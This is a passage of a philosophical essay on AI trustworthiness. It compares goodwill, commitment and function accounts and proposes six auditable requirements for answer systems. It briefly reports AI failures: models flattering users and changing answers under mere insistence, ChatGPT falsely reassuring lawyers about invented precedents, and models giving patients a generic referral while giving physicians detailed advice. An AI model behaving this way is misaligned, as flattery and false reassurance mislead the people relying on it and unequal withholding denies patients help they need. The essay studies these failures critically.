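Katherine Hawley bases trustworthiness on commitment rather than goodwill. If you often bring too much lunch to work and I eat the leftovers, I rely on you, but I can't complain when there are none. I could complain if we regularly ate together and you had told me what you would bring the next day. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, explain that for Hawley, trustworthy people are those who avoid unfulfilled commitments, who take care over what they commit to and then do it, whatever their motives.

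Simion and Kelp doubt that this account works for AI. An AI system doesn't commit itself to anything, so its commitments would have to come from its design. A cancer-detection program designed without the ability to recognise the simplest tumours would still do everything its design required. On this account, it would be no less trustworthy than a program that finds them. A self-driving car that rejected every destination entered would also break no commitments, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

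On their own account, trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, and anything with a function has obligations of a kind. For instance, a heart ought to pump blood. An artefact's *design function* is what its makers intended it to do. Its *etiological function* is what earlier things of its kind did for people that helps explain why such things still exist. If the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority. Cancer-detection programs exist because they find tumours, so one that misses simple tumours is less trustworthy even if it works as designed.

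These accounts differ on whether a good thermometer is trustworthy. They also differ on a toxicologist who gives accurate answers to keep her licence but doesn't care about the people who ask, and on an answer system that is usually right.

| Account | Is the thermometer trustworthy? | Is the toxicologist? | Is the answer system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier, Jones) | No | No | Only if it has goodwill |
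| Commitment (Hawley) | The question doesn't arise | Yes, if she keeps her commitments | Only if its company's commitments count as its own |
| Function (Simion and Kelp) | Yes | Yes, if she meets her obligations | Yes, if its function is to inform |

The toxicologist is a problem for the goodwill account because the resident would do well to believe her even though she doesn't care. But goodwill makes the most difference when there is no rule to follow. A toxicologist who cared, for example, might also ask whether there was a baby in the house.

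The function account is the most favourable to answer systems, but on this account their trustworthiness depends on what they are for. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that the account extends beyond systems whose function is to represent facts. YouTube's recommender is there to keep people watching, and it could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, much as someone can be a trustworthy gang member. That is consistent, but it doesn't help the resident. If answer systems have survived because users enjoy the replies, a system that flatters its users may be working properly. So we have to specify that we want the system to be trustworthy as a source of information.

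### Two frameworks from 2026

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, set out what this role requires without assuming that AI has beliefs or intentions. Philosophers commonly hold that a trustworthy testifier is competent and responsive to the audience's situation. From this, Karnatak and colleagues derive three conditions, which a system must meet in addition to being accurate:

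- *Epistemic humility*: the system shows users where its competence ends and what to do about it, and doesn't drop the warning when they press for confirmation.
- *Epistemic access*: users can find out what evidence supports a claim and why the system chose it, and can challenge the answer.
- *Resistance to epistemic injustice*: the system doesn't discount people's knowledge, or their need for guidance, because of who they are.

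IatroBench, a 2026 medical benchmark, presented the same clinical facts in 22 scenarios as either a patient's question or a physician's. The five models in this comparison gave more complete guidance to the physician. In one case, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a drug dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral. An automated grader found no harm from withheld help in 73% of the replies that a physician had rated as harmful.

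Karnatak and colleagues argue that doing well on one condition can't make up for failing another, so an average score may hide a serious failure. They let the required level of each condition vary with the context.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), writing from inside Google about systems more autonomous than answer systems, propose three properties of a trustworthy agent: competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. Competence includes keeping connected facts up to date, so an agent that learns there is a new pope should also update what it says about the Catholic church's views. To be falsifiable, an agent needs an audit trail for its conclusions and should state what would overturn them. The virtues include truthfulness and willingness to revise beliefs, which Marchal and colleagues judge by behaviour, whatever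 the agent's internal states. They add that trustworthiness depends partly on surrounding institutions, as it does for scientists who face peer review and penalties for dishonesty.

### Six requirements that someone could check

Both frameworks are mainly statements of principle. Together with the theories of testimony, they suggest six requirements that an auditor could test.

| Requirement | Theory that demands it | Possible measure |
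|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the kind of question asked | Reliabilist | Share of displayed answers that are right, by topic, place and type of user |
| Signals that separate strong answers from weak ones | Reductionist | Accuracy of answers with and without a warning |
| Traceable sources | Reductionist and assurance | Share of claims that ordinary users can confirm from the cited page in a few minutes |
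| Resistance to flattery | Reliabilist | How often answers change when users merely insist, and when they offer good evidence |
| Correction that reaches the people misled | Brandom's account of assertion | Share of those who received a known error who get a correction, and how soon |
| Someone who must answer | Assurance | Share of complaints that get an explanation from someone able to change the system |

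**Accuracy.** Reliabilists need a success rate for the relevant kind of question, and even specialised products can do badly. Karnatak and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Magesh and others of three legal research tools that base their answers on real legal sources. The tested versions hallucinated in response to 17% to 33% of the questions. The vendors may have improved these tools since, but the study shows that searching good sources doesn't guarantee good answers.

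Reductionists think a hearer needs reasons to believe the particular answer given, and a well-placed warning lets the hearer know when those reasons are missing. MetaMedQA, a 2025 medical test, measured whether models can identify questions for which none of the answer options is right. Models that did well on ordinary medical questions couldn't reliably do this. Judging by the Artificial Analysis scores, some newer models decline to answer far more often when they would otherwise be wrong.

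Warnings also have to be informative to users. AVA, a system that answers policy questions from World Bank reports, has had more than 2,200 professional users in 116 countries. When it had about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40–70% of the time, and users took this as a sign of the system's limits. With more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to treat a refusal as information about the evidence.

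A bad signal can be worse than none, because it misleads the people who pay attention to it. Karnatak and colleagues therefore recommend basing warnings on evidence such as whether the retrieved sources agree. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute, since it tends to be high whether or not the answer is right.

**Sources.** A citation gives the reader evidence beyond the system's word. If somebody vouches for the cited page, the reader also has an assurance, at least for what the page says. But the number of citations doesn't show whether they support the answer. The errors in the legal study included real cases that didn't support the claims attached to them. A lawyer has to read such a case to discover that the tool has misapplied it, but can reject an invented one on finding that it doesn't exist. The broadcasters' test of news answers found the same weakness.

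A system that flatters users, giving answers that depend on what they hope to hear, doesn't reliably track the facts. In the case of the lawyers who cited invented precedents, Karnatak and colleagues count ChatGPT's later reassurance as a separate failure, because a system with better first answers could still wrongly reassure a user who asks for confirmation. The five-exchange test described earlier showed that recent models still have this problem. A test for flattery should also include users who are right to object, because otherwise a system that never changed its answers would pass.

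**Correction.** On Brandom's account, a speaker who can't defend a claim has to retract it. With an answer system, the retraction should reach everyone who received the claim, including people who don't know there was anything to challenge. Companies don't appear to publish figures on how many misled users later learn of an error. The Munich case isn't encouraging, since a similar overview was still appearing after the publisher complained.

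The assurance view requires a speaker who accepts responsibility for what is said. Current systems can't do this, so a person or company has to. The Munich and Air Canada rulings show that courts can sometimes force a company to answer for what its system displays. But they are little evidence of what happens to ordinary complaints from people without lawyers, which an auditor would need to measure.

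### Which requirement would have protected the resident

Testing accuracy in each district would have exposed the fault in the water system before release, though an overall score would have hidden it. Even without that test, the requirement for signals would have prevented the error. If the company had required important qualifications to appear wherever the answer did, the display would have kept the model's sentence about the districts, and the resident would have had a reason to look up the district before filling a glass.

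Traceable sources would have helped only if the resident had opened the press release and read past its heading. Resistance to flattery was irrelevant, because the resident hadn't expressed an opinion. Correction would have come too late for this resident, though it could have protected others. Having to answer for mistakes might have given the company a reason to test the display, but wouldn't by itself have changed the reply. The case supports Karnatak and colleagues' point about averages, since even a system with a perfect score for correction would have corrected the reply only after the resident drank.

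### A well-governed instrument?

A pressure gauge in a well-run factory could meet nearly all of these requirements. It is accurate within a stated range, and a light comes on when the pressure is outside that range. It has a calibration certificate, and its readings don't depend on what the operator hopes to see. The manufacturer sends out recall notices, and an engineer is responsible for the gauge. Yet nobody would call it a trustworthy testifier, so an answer system that met the whole list might also be just a well-governed instrument.

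In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024), Ophelia Deroy and a co-author argue that developing "morally trustworthy" AI is unethical because it encourages trust in something that can't be trustworthy. They also consider it unnecessary, because people can rely on a system to the right degree if it communicates how reliable it is.

This seems right about the software on its own, but trustworthiness may belong to the system and the institution together. Song (2023) argues in *Network of AI and trustworthy* that AI is part of a network that includes people, and that we can trust the network if its technology is reliable and its people are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every device works. The water example supports their objection. We have to judge the network by what it does as a whole, so the requirements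 apply to displayed answers and to what happens after a complaint.

Kelp and Simion also think that being betrayed by a network is no more plausible than being betrayed by an AI. This is less convincing when a company runs the network, because people feel betrayed by companies that break their promises, and Jones counted firms among the things we can trust.

Including the company also changes what the user depends on. The gauge will probably work next month much as it does today, but the company can replace the model, shorten the display or accept a new advertiser overnight, so a record of accuracy covers only the system as it was. The user must also rely on the company to use its discretion well, as parents rely on a babysitter. Hawley's account fits better here than it did for software alone, because a company can commit to testing complete replies before every update and to displaying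 important qualifications. If it made those promises and then kept the length limit after the resident complained, it would have let the resident down.

A company that kept such promises could deserve trust without testifying. Premise 5, that only what testifies can be a trustworthy *testifier*, is still true, but it doesn't rule out trustworthy sources that don't testify. To be a testifier as well, the company would have to take responsibility for the system's answers as its own statements, and it could credibly do so only for the kinds of question it had tested. For other questions, the resident would be using an instrument that a trustworthy company maintains.
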